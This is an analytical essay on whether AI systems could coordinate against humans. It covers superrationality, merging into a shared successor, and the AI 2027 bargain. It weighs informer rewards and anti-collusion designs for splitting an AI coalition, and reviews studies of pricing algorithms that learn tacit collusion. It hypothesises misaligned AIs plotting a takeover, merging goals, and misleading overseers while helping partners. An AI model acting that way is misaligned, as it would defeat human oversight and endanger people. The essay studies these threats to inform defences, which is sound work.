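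This only weakly supports the idea that transparency leads AIs to cooperate. The players met repeatedly, so they could also cooperate by copying each other's last move, as people do without seeing any code. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Newer models would probably read code better, but the experiment doesn't show that this would have made the cooperative type win.

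### Reasoning alike

Two AIs might cooperate without inspecting each other if each expects the other to reason as it does. If each knows that the other will make the same decision, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better for both. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Barasz and colleagues trace the argument to the 1960s and quote a version by the game theorist J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum.

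The players don't have to be certain that they will choose alike. If one AI thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, and treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 3(1 − *p*). Cooperation is better when *p* is above two-thirds. The condition is the same for reading code, because both cases depend on how closely the partner's choice follows one's own.

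But philosophers disagree about whether a choice should count as evidence in this way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and colleagues, connects the question to Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but the predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes can't remove the money. People who would take both boxes for that reason would also defect against an exact copy of themselves, since their choice doesn't cause the copy's. Others reply that the two copies are running the same calculation, so choosing its result means choosing for both.

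Two AIs can therefore cooperate by reasoning alike only if both accept this kind of argument and each knows that the other does. Hofstadter thought it was enough to know that the other player had similar mental abilities, a claim Barasz and colleagues call controversial. Two equally intelligent AIs could still reach different conclusions because one has more to gain from betrayal. An AI could also imitate the reasoning it expects its partner to share and then defect.

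### Merging into one successor

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested that AIs could avoid having to keep promises by becoming a single agent. Dai compared two AIs to two companies, which have to bargain and enforce contracts if they trade, or supervise managers and employees whose interests differ from the owners' if they merge. Two AIs could instead build a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals, and then give it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

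For example, suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. There are 100 units of resources, and each AI values its share at the square root of its size. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and the winner gets the remaining 80. The paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.6 × √80 to it, the same as getting about 29 units for certain. Fighting is worth 0.4 × √80 to the staple AI, the same as about 13 units for certain. Both would therefore prefer any successor that uses between 29 and 87 units for paperclips and the rest for staples.

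If *w* is the weight on paperclips, the successor divides the resources between paperclips and staples in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)²:

| Weight on paperclips | Units for paperclips | Units for staples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 84 | 16 |

Both AIs prefer every row to war, but the paperclip AI likes the last row best and the staple AI likes the first. Merging removes the risk that one of them breaks the deal, but they still have to agree on its terms. Each could threaten the other or hold out for a better offer, and the negotiations could fail.

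Choosing weights also has technical problems. Doubling every number in an AI's goal changes none of its decisions, but it doubles that goal's influence on the sum, so "equal weights" means nothing until the AIs agree on a common scale. If neither goal has diminishing returns, a successor with equal weights is indifferent between all divisions of resources. But if one AI wants staples, and staples take 1% fewer resources to make than what the other AI wants, the successor makes only staples. The AIs could avoid this by fixing their shares in advance or by drawing the weights in a lottery. If they disagree about the future, each will also want the successor to favour its goal in the futures it thinks most likely, so whichever AI predicts better ends up with more.

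Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson had compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where it matters most that the locals obey laws that protect your savings. Dai replied that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If so, Assadi's argument that AIs would respect human property to protect their own would be much weaker.

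Dai also noticed that an AI that humans can shut down or alter seemingly couldn't merge with one that they can't. He worried that safe AIs would lose out to AIs that were free to merge. But human control also makes merging harder, because nobody would want to give half their assets to a successor that one side's owners could later rewrite.

### The bargain in AI 2027

One ending of the scenario forecast AI 2027 relies on merging. The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a treaty under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, which runs on new chips built to reveal tampering. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though people think it will enforce peace between the two countries. Because the two AIs merge instead of dividing territory, the world becomes unipolar.

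For two rival AIs to replace themselves with a shared successor, they have to agree on how much weight each one's goals get, even though one country is ahead. Each must be able to tell that the successor has the agreed goals and that the other AI hasn't planted a hidden flaw in it. Neither can keep a secret copy of itself with enough hardware to matter. They also have to replace the old chips in stages, so that neither side can win by stopping halfway. Dai raised a related problem in 2008. Minds that can rewrite themselves might adopt a common goal under the supervision of a trusted third party, but there is no third party when only two groups are left. In AI 2027, chips that both sides can check take the place of the third party.

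Today's neural networks have no explicit list of goals that could be combined with another AI's. Any goals a network has are spread across billions of numbers, and the AI itself may not be able to describe them. Defenders of merging reply that two AIs need only find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, then train a successor on a weighted average of the two evaluations. They add that AIs whose goals were easy to separate from the rest of the network would outcompete the others, because they could merge.

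That reply assumes that training on an evaluation reliably produces an AI that wants what the evaluation rewards. If training worked that way, humans would be much closer to solving alignment, and the two AIs might not have been misaligned. An AI can copy itself exactly without understanding its own goals, but it can't blend itself with a rival without that understanding. The bargain in AI 2027 therefore seems to require AIs that can align a new system much better than their developers could align them.

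### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model could avoid most of these problems if they care about the same thing in the world. Two copies that both want as many paperclips as possible have no reason to betray each other. If each values the total score in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 4, one-sided defection 2 and mutual defection 0, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

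Copies of the same model can have different goals. If each copy's goal is to make its own user rich, two copies with different users are rivals. The cooperative and deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment all ran on Kimi K2, and differences in their instructions were enough to make some of them try to exploit others. The experiment didn't test whether copies cooperate when they know they are copies, so it doesn't rule out that they would.

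A copy also has to know that it is dealing with another copy. A human tester or a different model could imitate a copy, and a copy that a developer has trained further may have slightly different goals. Other agreements can be harder to enforce because AIs are easy to copy. The police can find a person who breaks a contract, but an AI that breaks one might have copies running anywhere in the world.

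Being copies of one another would unite AIs from the same developer more easily than AIs from rival developers. An American AI and a Chinese AI, for example, would still need another reason to trust each other.

### Would the ability to coordinate arrive suddenly?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, has argued that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree, that current AIs can't merge, and that different AIs will improve at different rates. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so no flawlessly coordinated coalition would arise while humans were still in charge. He argues that any concentration of power would be gradual, and people could notice the harm and pull back. A critic replied that a gradual start doesn't stop more advanced AIs from eventually acting as one.

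Duclaux and colleagues' simulations suggest another problem for Barnett's argument. The programs' knowledge of one another rose in steps of 0.01, but their behaviour went from complete defection to complete cooperation in a single step. Real AIs may not have such a sharp threshold, but if they do, people watching for a slow increase in collusion might see none until it was nearly complete. Barnett's argument also depends on how long the gradual period lasts, because a few months might be too short for governments to respond.

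### AI trust and human oversight use the same tools

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that even AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. One commenter thought such an alliance unlikely, because companies would oversee their AIs closely and effectively. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take powerful alignment techniques for granted, and that his essay was only about what would happen if AIs did aim to defeat humanity. The commenter replied that the objection didn't depend on such techniques, because the AIs would need some way to trust each other, and nearly every method the commenter had seen proposed would also help humans oversee them. If AIs coordinated by email, for example, a human could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. If they could inspect each other's goals, their developers could use the same techniques to check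 whether those goals were dangerous. On this view, how hard it is to create trust between AIs is linked to how hard it is to align them.

Developers also have better access to their own models than rival AIs do. A company can examine every number inside its model, run it thousands of times and record its outputs, while another company's AI would normally see only the model's behaviour. The commenter thought it unclear why AIs with different owners would ever be transparent enough to one another to merge or read each other's code.

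The main weakness of this argument is that an AI would want to help its partner inspect it but would want to mislead its overseers. It could point the partner to the relevant parts of its network, or use a method of checking that humans couldn't follow. An AI much more capable than the tools used to examine it might also learn to fool them. But overseers can ask an AI for the same demonstration it would give a partner, and a refusal would be some evidence that it is hiding something.

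AIs that cooperate because they reason alike would be harder to catch, since they would exchange no messages. But if copies of a model all reason the same way, overseers could run one copy in a sealed test to see what the rest would do, as long as that copy couldn't tell it was being tested.

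## Could humans split a coalition of AIs?

An AI that keeps a secret pact only because it benefits from doing so might break the pact for a better offer. The simplest offer is to give the AI something it values if it tells its overseers about a planned takeover and shows them the evidence.

### What an informer would cost

Suppose n AIs plan a takeover that succeeds with probability p. They divide the future equally if it succeeds and get nothing if it fails, so each AI's expected share is p/n. With Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences and an 80% chance of success, that is 0.8/20, or 4% of the future. An AI that cares only about the size of its own share would do better by informing on the others if it could count on a reward worth more than 4%.

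To leave all twenty AIs as well off as they would expect to be after attempting a takeover, humans would have to give up 80% of the future. But if one informer can stop the plot, humans can promise 5% to the first AI that brings proof and keep the other 95%. Without the proof requirement, an AI could collect the reward by inventing a plot.

If the plotters doubt one another, a smaller reward can persuade one to inform. Suppose each of the twenty AIs informs with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For an AI deciding whether to stay silent itself, the chance that the other nineteen all do so is about 38%. If a successful plot would give it 4% of the future, its expected share from staying silent is 0.38 × 0.04, or about 1.5%, so a reward of 2% would tempt it to inform. If the AIs can all work this out, each has more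 reason to expect betrayal, and the plot may unravel. Larger plots are more fragile. With a hundred AIs, the chance that all stay silent is below 1%.

These results assume that the AIs decide separately. Twenty copies of one model, facing the same offer, would probably all make the same choice. If each copy still has a 5% chance of informing, all twenty stay silent 95% of the time. The reward is also less tempting if each copy expects the others to do what it does. If all twenty informed and split a 5% reward, each would get 0.25%, compared with 4% for staying silent. Humans would have to offer more than 80% to change the copies' minds, which is as much as it would take to buy off all twenty.

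Mixed groups fall in between. If the twenty AIs are five copies each of four different models, they make only four separate decisions, and the chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.95⁴, or 81%. There may be even fewer separate decisions than models, since models from different developers tend to make the same errors.

Rewards also fail if the AIs don't believe they will receive them. An AI that gives humans a 50% chance of keeping their promise needs an offer above 8%, and one that gives them a 10% chance needs an offer above 40%. Such distrust would be reasonable, because an AI that has informed has nothing left to bargain with and has just revealed to its overseers that it was part of a plot. One participant in the discussion between Yudkowsky and Drexler pointed out that humans would stop using any model they caught deceiving them, so a single truthful AI could get all the others taken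 out of use. That gives each AI a strong reason to inform first, but only if humans are known to spare informers.

The two sides may also disagree about p. If officials think a takeover has a 20% chance of success, they will value each AI's place in the plot at 1% of the future and may consider a 2% reward generous. An AI that puts the chance at 80% would value its place at 4% and turn the reward down. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between AIs and humans to learn from. People who have only known obedient machines may also assume they are certain to win and so see no need to offer anything.

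### Making a pact hard to form

Drexler would rather arrange things so that the AIs have trouble forming a pact in the first place. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates a list of conditions from an earlier technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plot survives | The plot fails |
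| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | Many rounds, with visible actions | One decision at a time, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | All systems know how things stand | Systems lack this shared knowledge |

The rows on numbers, defectors and similarity correspond to the informer arithmetic. Repetition matters because AIs that meet often can reward loyalty and punish betrayal. Drexler would use a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems, so it couldn't return a favour or punish a betrayal. To collude, a system that reviews a plan without knowing who wrote it or whether a plot exists would also have to give up a sure reward for reporting a flaw, in the hope of helping partners it can't identify.

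He thinks developers would choose most of these conditions anyway, because several competing proposals produce better answers than one and critics with different training catch different mistakes. For large tasks, he describes an "agency architecture" modelled on human organisations. AI models compete to propose plans, other systems compete to find problems with them, and humans use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry out the work in small steps, while monitoring systems check budgets and milestones and report to humans. The arrangement could be superintelligent at its job without containing any single superintelligent agent.

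A critic of the proposal doubted that several of the conditions would hold in practice. Developers make money by connecting models to the internet, where it is hard to limit which systems communicate with each other. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they share a lot of knowledge. The critic also thought it fairly likely that copies would collude, and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler answered that he claimed only that *some* arrangements would prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that wouldn't don't refute him. Where copies might collude, he would count them as a single source of information and have different systems do the checking.

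That answer is logically sound, but it shows only that a safe design exists, not that companies will build one. Developers have since given many agents memory, internet access and tasks that last for hours, and they run very large numbers of copies of a few models. Each of those choices moves a system toward the left-hand column of the table.

Another commenter disputed that larger numbers make plots harder, noting that dictators often purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle has a better chance of finding enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans. Both can be right, because some plots need everyone's silence while others need only enough participants. Suppose fifteen of the twenty AIs are enough for a takeover, and each AI independently has a 5% chance of refusing to join but does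 nothing to stop the others. At least fifteen will then join more than 99.9% of the time. Large numbers help humans only if a defector exposes the plot while humans can still stop it.

### Training AIs to oppose one another

Christiano approached the problem through training. His *On heterogeneous objectives*, which Drexler dates to 2015, begins with the case for worrying. In his example, two AIs each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1 point. If the other AI interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other AI earns 1. Each AI seems to gain by stopping the other, so a naive designer would expect no thefts.

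*On heterogeneous objectives* then shows how easily this reasoning fails. If the AIs can commit to a rule such as "I will stop you only if you stop me", both steal every day. If they can't commit but meet repeatedly, each can threaten to start interfering as soon as the other does. An AI that betrays the other gains 1 extra point today and loses 1 point on every later day, so the arrangement holds as long as tomorrow counts at least half as much as today. If they meet only once, they may still cooperate by observing each other's reasoning, communicating, or predicting how the other thinks. Christiano didn't claim that this list was complete.

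Christiano nevertheless thought that ordinary training would not produce this behaviour. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly shows a model a situation and adjusts it slightly towards whatever would have scored better there. A model that lets a theft pass scores worse than one that stops it, so training pushes it towards stopping thefts and gives it no credit for any favour its partner might later do in return. Christiano supported this with a mathematical guarantee. In problems where small improvements reliably lead to the best solution, the trained model does nearly as well over time as any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations. A model that always stopped thefts would have done much better than one that colluded, so the guarantee rules out collusion in those problems.

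He also expected engineers to want to fix collusion for their own reasons. A self-driving car would be dangerous if its vision system learned to distort its reports so that the control system scored better.

Real neural networks don't meet the condition for the guarantee. Christiano acknowledged another gap in his argument, since training might produce a planner with its own goals, which might collude even though the training process has no tendency to. He saw little reason to expect this at the time. He also agreed that if someone combines several agents with conflicting long-term goals, they should expect the agents to pursue only some mixture of those goals. His argument therefore covers systems that developers train on one immediate output at a time, not agents like Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences.

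*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, argues that serious proposals don't depend on what AIs have an incentive to do. Developers can search for systems that compete well, for example by training until they find an AI that raises convincing objections to other AIs' plans. Christiano argues that to show such checks would fail, Yudkowsky would have to establish both that AIs will want to cooperate with one another and that no activity humans can verify and train for would work as a check. He accuses Yudkowsky of jumping back and forth between the two claims.

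Yudkowsky had long been skeptical of such designs. Christiano's earlier essay quotes Yudkowsky's advice that if you can't do something safely with one AI, you shouldn't imagine you can do it safely with two or more. In his view, hiding a partner's identity wouldn't prevent cooperation either, because a superintelligence could still estimate the odds across a range of possible partners.

His most serious answer concerns behaviour during training. Christiano concedes much of it, and has himself argued that influence-seeking systems would do well in training. An AI that argues fiercely against its rivals in training may therefore be sincere or may be waiting for a case that matters, and humans can't tell which from its training record.

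However, if a critic points out a real flaw and people can confirm it, the objection is useful whatever the critic's motive. Christiano thinks that checking an answer is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development. To protect a plot, every critic would have to keep quiet about the one flaw that matters, even though any of them would score well by reporting it. This gives humans an advantage when they can check the work, such as a proof or software that either runs or fails, but it helps much less with a ten-year economic plan.

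### When humans are worth having as an ally

Humans could also split a coalition by joining part of it, if they could trust their partners not to turn on them afterwards. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin work out who ends up in power when nobody can make a binding promise.

Each player in their model has a fixed strength. Any group with more than half of the total strength can expel everyone else, and its members then divide the spoils in proportion to their strength. But a majority within the winning group could expel the rest in turn, so players have to think ahead. A group is stable if it contains no smaller stable group that holds a majority of its strength. Each player's share is larger when the ruling group is weaker, so the weakest stable group with a majority of the original total ends up ruling.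 If no smaller group qualifies, everyone stays.

Take three AIs with strengths 3, 4 and 5, and humans with strength 1. The total is 13, so a group needs more than 6.5 to take power. These are the groups that could do it:

| Group | Combined strength | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 7 | No, 4 is more than half |
| 3, 5 | 8 | No, 5 is more than half |
| Humans, 3, 4 | 8 | Yes, 4 is exactly half |
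| 4, 5 | 9 | No, 5 is more than half |
| Humans, 3, 5 | 9 | No, 5 is more than half |
| Humans, 4, 5 | 10 | Yes, 5 is exactly half |
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | Yes, 5 is less than half |

The weakest stable group is the humans and the two weaker AIs. They expel the strongest AI, and the humans get 12.5% of the spoils. The AI with strength 3 gets 37.5% and the AI with strength 4 gets 50%, compared with 25% and 33% if the three AIs ruled together.

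The two weaker AIs need the humans because they can't trust each other. If they expelled the strongest AI without the humans, the one with strength 4 would then overpower the one with strength 3. Humans add just enough strength to the weaker side to prevent that.

If the humans' strength falls to 0.5, the AI with strength 4 could overpower the humans and the AI with strength 3 combined, and the AI with strength 5 could overpower the humans and the AI with strength 4 combined. Neither of those groups is stable any longer, so the three AIs rule together and the humans get nothing.

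The first result depends on an exact tie. The humans and the weakest AI together are as strong as the AI with strength 4, and the model requires more than half of the total strength to expel anyone. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume for their main result that no two groups are equal in strength, so that result doesn't cover this example. If the humans' strength were 0.99, they would be expelled, and if it were 1.01, they would be safe.

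If there are three AIs and none can overpower the other two, weak humans can earn a place in a stable alliance when their strength exceeds the gap between two of the AIs. If the AIs had strengths of 4.9, 5 and 5.1, humans with less than 1% of the total power could make an alliance stable. A close race is therefore good for humans in this model. If all three AIs doubled in strength and the humans didn't, the gaps would double too, and humans who had only just qualified would no longer do so.

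The model also raises a problem for Yudkowsky's coalition. When players are almost equal in strength, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. A group of four to six can't last because three of its members could expel the others and then remain stable. If there were no other players, twenty nearly equal AIs would therefore shrink to fifteen. The five facing expulsion would have a reason to inform humans about the coalition, if they could tell in advance which five they were. An expulsion after a takeover wouldn't help humans much, since fifteen superintelligences are as dangerous as twenty.

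The model makes simplifying assumptions that matter here. It assumes that a majority always wins without losses and that everyone knows everyone's strength. It also treats humans as one player, although in practice governments would be competing for the same AI allies. If humanity were divided into rival blocs, each might be too weak to be worth including in a coalition.

### Paying an AI and keeping the promise

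An AI can't benefit much from a reward it isn't allowed to own. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein proposed to promote peace would therefore also make it easier to reward AIs that inform on a coalition. An AI that could sue its overseers over an unpaid reward would have to trust the court instead of the overseers.

Owning property worth more than 4% of the future could also keep an AI out of the plot. Humans couldn't give all twenty AIs that much, since it would again take 80% of the future. But if one informer is enough, only one or two of the AIs need that much property.

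Since 2025, some safety researchers have proposed deals with AIs that are already misaligned. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) suggests that developers compensate such an AI for revealing its misalignment and working for them. An early system might accept because it is probably too weak to take over alone, and its developer will soon replace it with another model that may have different goals. So its p in the informer arithmetic is small and may fall to zero with the next release.

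Developers would find it hard to make such an offer believable. They routinely test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes that developers adopt a special phrase and never lie in any message that contains it. Models could trust the phrase because of the developers' record of honesty, so a single lie could make the phrase useless.

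Goldstein worries more about whether AIs could keep promises to humans. An AI that grows stronger is like Fearon's rising state, which cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. He expects some AI abilities to appear suddenly as developers use more data and computing power, which would rule out the small yearly adjustments that can keep the peace.

Some bargains make the problem worse because they are about power itself. Humans might want an off-switch, for example, while AIs might want permission to improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little would cause some of the power shift that humans fear. This also limits what humans can safely offer. Rewarding an AI with more computing power would strengthen it, so promising money or resources later would be safer.

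Any deal for humans and AIs to live side by side for decades needs both sides to be trustworthy. A deal in which one AI informs on the others avoids much of this difficulty, because the AI hands over its evidence first and after that only the humans have a promise to keep. Humans could therefore still trade a promise for information from a single AI, even if humans and AIs can't agree on a lasting peace.

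Goldstein adds that a war between humans and AIs could be harder to limit than a war between humans. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars small by stopping at obvious lines that both sides recognised, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. In his example game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will do the same. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, so they and humans would share fewer obvious lines to stop at.

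Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities more carefully, capping their growth, and giving AIs physical territory so that both sides have similar things to protect. He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a new democratic state of their own. These two options would affect a coalition very differently. Goldstein describes how AIs might organise themselves, starting with strikes and shared research and moving on to police forces and taxes, and suggests they could punish AIs that refused to join cyberattacks. An informer who expects retaliation from its former partners needs a much larger reward, and an AI state would have the means to retaliate. Citizenship in different countries would tie AIs to separate courts and governments, each with its own reasons to protect an AI that came forward.

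## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

Christiano's cookie thieves were a thought experiment, but sellers do use software to set prices, and their programs may compete thousands of times. If the programs keep prices high together, customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when sellers do it without an agreement, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Yudkowsky's superintelligences would understand the deal they were making, but if simple pricing programs collude without understanding anything about their rivals, a coalition might need much less intelligence than he assumes.

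### How punishment can keep prices high

*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) analyses a market with two sellers and only two possible prices. Each item costs 1 to supply. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither seller would want to change its price alone. The monopoly price, 1.93, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The table shows a seller's profit in one period, multiplied by 100.

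| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.93** | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 36.8 | 22.3 |

If the sellers meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma: both charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each, though they would earn 33.8 each if both charged 1.93. If they meet repeatedly, they can sustain the higher price. Suppose both follow the rule "charge 1.93 if we both charged the same price last time, otherwise charge 1.47". A seller that undercuts gains 3.0 today but loses 11.5 next period, when both charge 1.47. After that, both return to 1.93. Undercutting therefore pays only if the seller values next period's profit less than about 27% as much as today's.

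This works without the sellers exchanging messages, but each must be able to see what the other charged. Under a harsher rule, called grim trigger, a seller responds to one price cut by keeping its own prices low forever. This would deter even sellers that value next period's profit at only 21% of today's, but a single mistake permanently ends cooperation. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm had learned a one-period punishment in simulated training.

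### What Calvano and colleagues found

In the best-known study of the subject, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two copies of a simple learning algorithm competed in the same market, choosing among fifteen prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The algorithms knew nothing about the market, had no instruction to collude and couldn't communicate. They learned the punishment rule without anyone programming it in.

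The method is called Q-learning. Each algorithm remembers the two prices from the last period, which gives 225 possible situations. For every situation and every price it could charge, it stores an estimate of the long-run profit, so it has a table of 3,375 numbers. After each period it updates the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

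Here α is how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is how much a profit next period is worth compared with one today. In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old estimate is 6.0, the seller earns 0.34, and the best estimate in the next situation is 6.2, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03.

An algorithm that always picked the price with the highest estimate would never test whether other prices were better. The pricing algorithm therefore picks at random at first and does so less and less often. In the main experiment, it still picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods.

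Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means the sellers earn no more than under competition, and a Δ of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions each, Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.85, the figure in the main experiment, each seller earns about 44% more than it would under competition.

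High prices could mean that the algorithms had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues looked for signs of a strategy. When they lowered δ to 0.35, which gave future profits little weight and should have made punishment matter less, Δ fell to 16%. Most of that 16% could come from the spacing of the fifteen available prices. Algorithms without memory, which can't punish, also priced almost competitively.

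They then waited until the algorithms had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and let both carry on as before. If both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm typically dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The price cut lowered the total profit of the algorithm that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts and then return to higher prices.

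### Too slow to matter?

The algorithms took a long time to learn this. At a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total it is trying to maximise. During those 165 periods, the algorithms price at random more than 164 times.

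Random pricing earns about 28.0 per period in this market, compared with 22.3 under competition, because most of the fifteen available prices are above the competitive one. If the prices were spread evenly on both sides of the competitive price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than competition. By this calculation, any gain the firms make in the period they care about comes from the set of prices they were given.

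The figure of 165 periods is less damaging than it sounds, because it is based on a very impatient firm. With five-minute periods, a δ of 0.95 means that the firm values a profit little more than an hour away at half as much as an immediate one. A real firm would look much further ahead. But when den Boer and colleagues tried values of δ closer to 1 in the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in collusive strategies fell towards zero, because the algorithms had too little time to learn the value of such distant profits.

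A firm might also earn more with a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues had Q-learning compete against Exp3, a standard algorithm with no memory of its rival's prices. The table shows a seller's profit over the whole relevant period, with δ at 0.9999, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Seller's algorithm | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
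|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 37% | 62% |
| Q-learning | 26% | 49% |

As before, much of the profit in every cell comes from the menu of prices, so the pattern across cells matters more than the amounts. A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both firms earn less if both switch from Q-learning to Exp3. Choosing an algorithm is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma, and two firms would have to agree to stay with Q-learning. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel, though it leaves open whether other algorithms could collude on their own.

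Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic algorithms, a newer type that uses neural networks and can choose any price instead of one from a short list. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at one price change every five minutes. That is much faster than Q-learning but still slow for a live market. The algorithms also learned to punish price cuts, but the punishments were strong enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

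Results also vary with details that a firm might choose for unrelated reasons. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that Q-learning doesn't collude if it experiments enough, and finds little evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. Other economists found that prices fall to the competitive level if short-sighted algorithms also work out what the prices they didn't charge would have earned and update their estimates for those prices.

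### High prices with no threats at all

Two algorithms can keep prices high without either one punishing the other for undercutting. Suppose each algorithm in the two-price market happened to try 1.47 mostly when its rival was also charging 1.47, and 1.93 mostly when its rival was charging 1.93. It would estimate a profit of about 22.3 at the low price and 33.8 at the high one, and so favor the high price. If both then stop experimenting, neither learns that charging 1.47 against a rival at 1.93 would earn 36.8. Economists call this spurious collusion, and call collusion genuine when the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

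In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of runs ended with both using strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts. The researchers also showed that prices can fall after a forced cut and then recover, as Calvano and colleagues observed, even when at least one seller could earn more by switching strategies.

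Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the full fifteen-price version. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, switched the learning off, and reproduced the original result. After a forced price cut, the rival dropped its price and both prices recovered in 98% of pairs. Then they forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival "punished" this too, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Another team had earlier found the same reaction to price rises.

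With learning off, the two algorithms' last prices determine their next ones, so the market can be traced from all 225 possible situations. In each of 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance, whether or not it was cheating.

A rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price, even an increase, could still deter cheating, so the decisive test is whether cheating is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single price cut usually isn't. But they also computed the best possible plan against each partner, which could involve cutting prices repeatedly and anticipating the partner's reaction. This plan earned 17.5% more on average than the algorithm's own strategy. In all but one pair, at least one of the two algorithms could have earned more by switching. They conclude that prices stayed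 high because neither algorithm ever tried the more profitable plan.

That is a stronger test than the original, which checked only single changes to the algorithm's learned strategy and found no profitable one in about half of the sessions. But the rival in these calculations never learns. A real rival would adapt to repeated undercutting, so the real gain from cheating might be smaller. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they settled, as in the original experiment, the gain was 10.4%. In an earlier exchange with different critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintained in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms that experiment at random do learn genuine collusion.

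### Petrol stations and shared software

Simulations can't show what happens when real firms adopt pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect a good year, so the researchers used adoption decisions made at a brand's headquarters to separate the effect of the software from local conditions.

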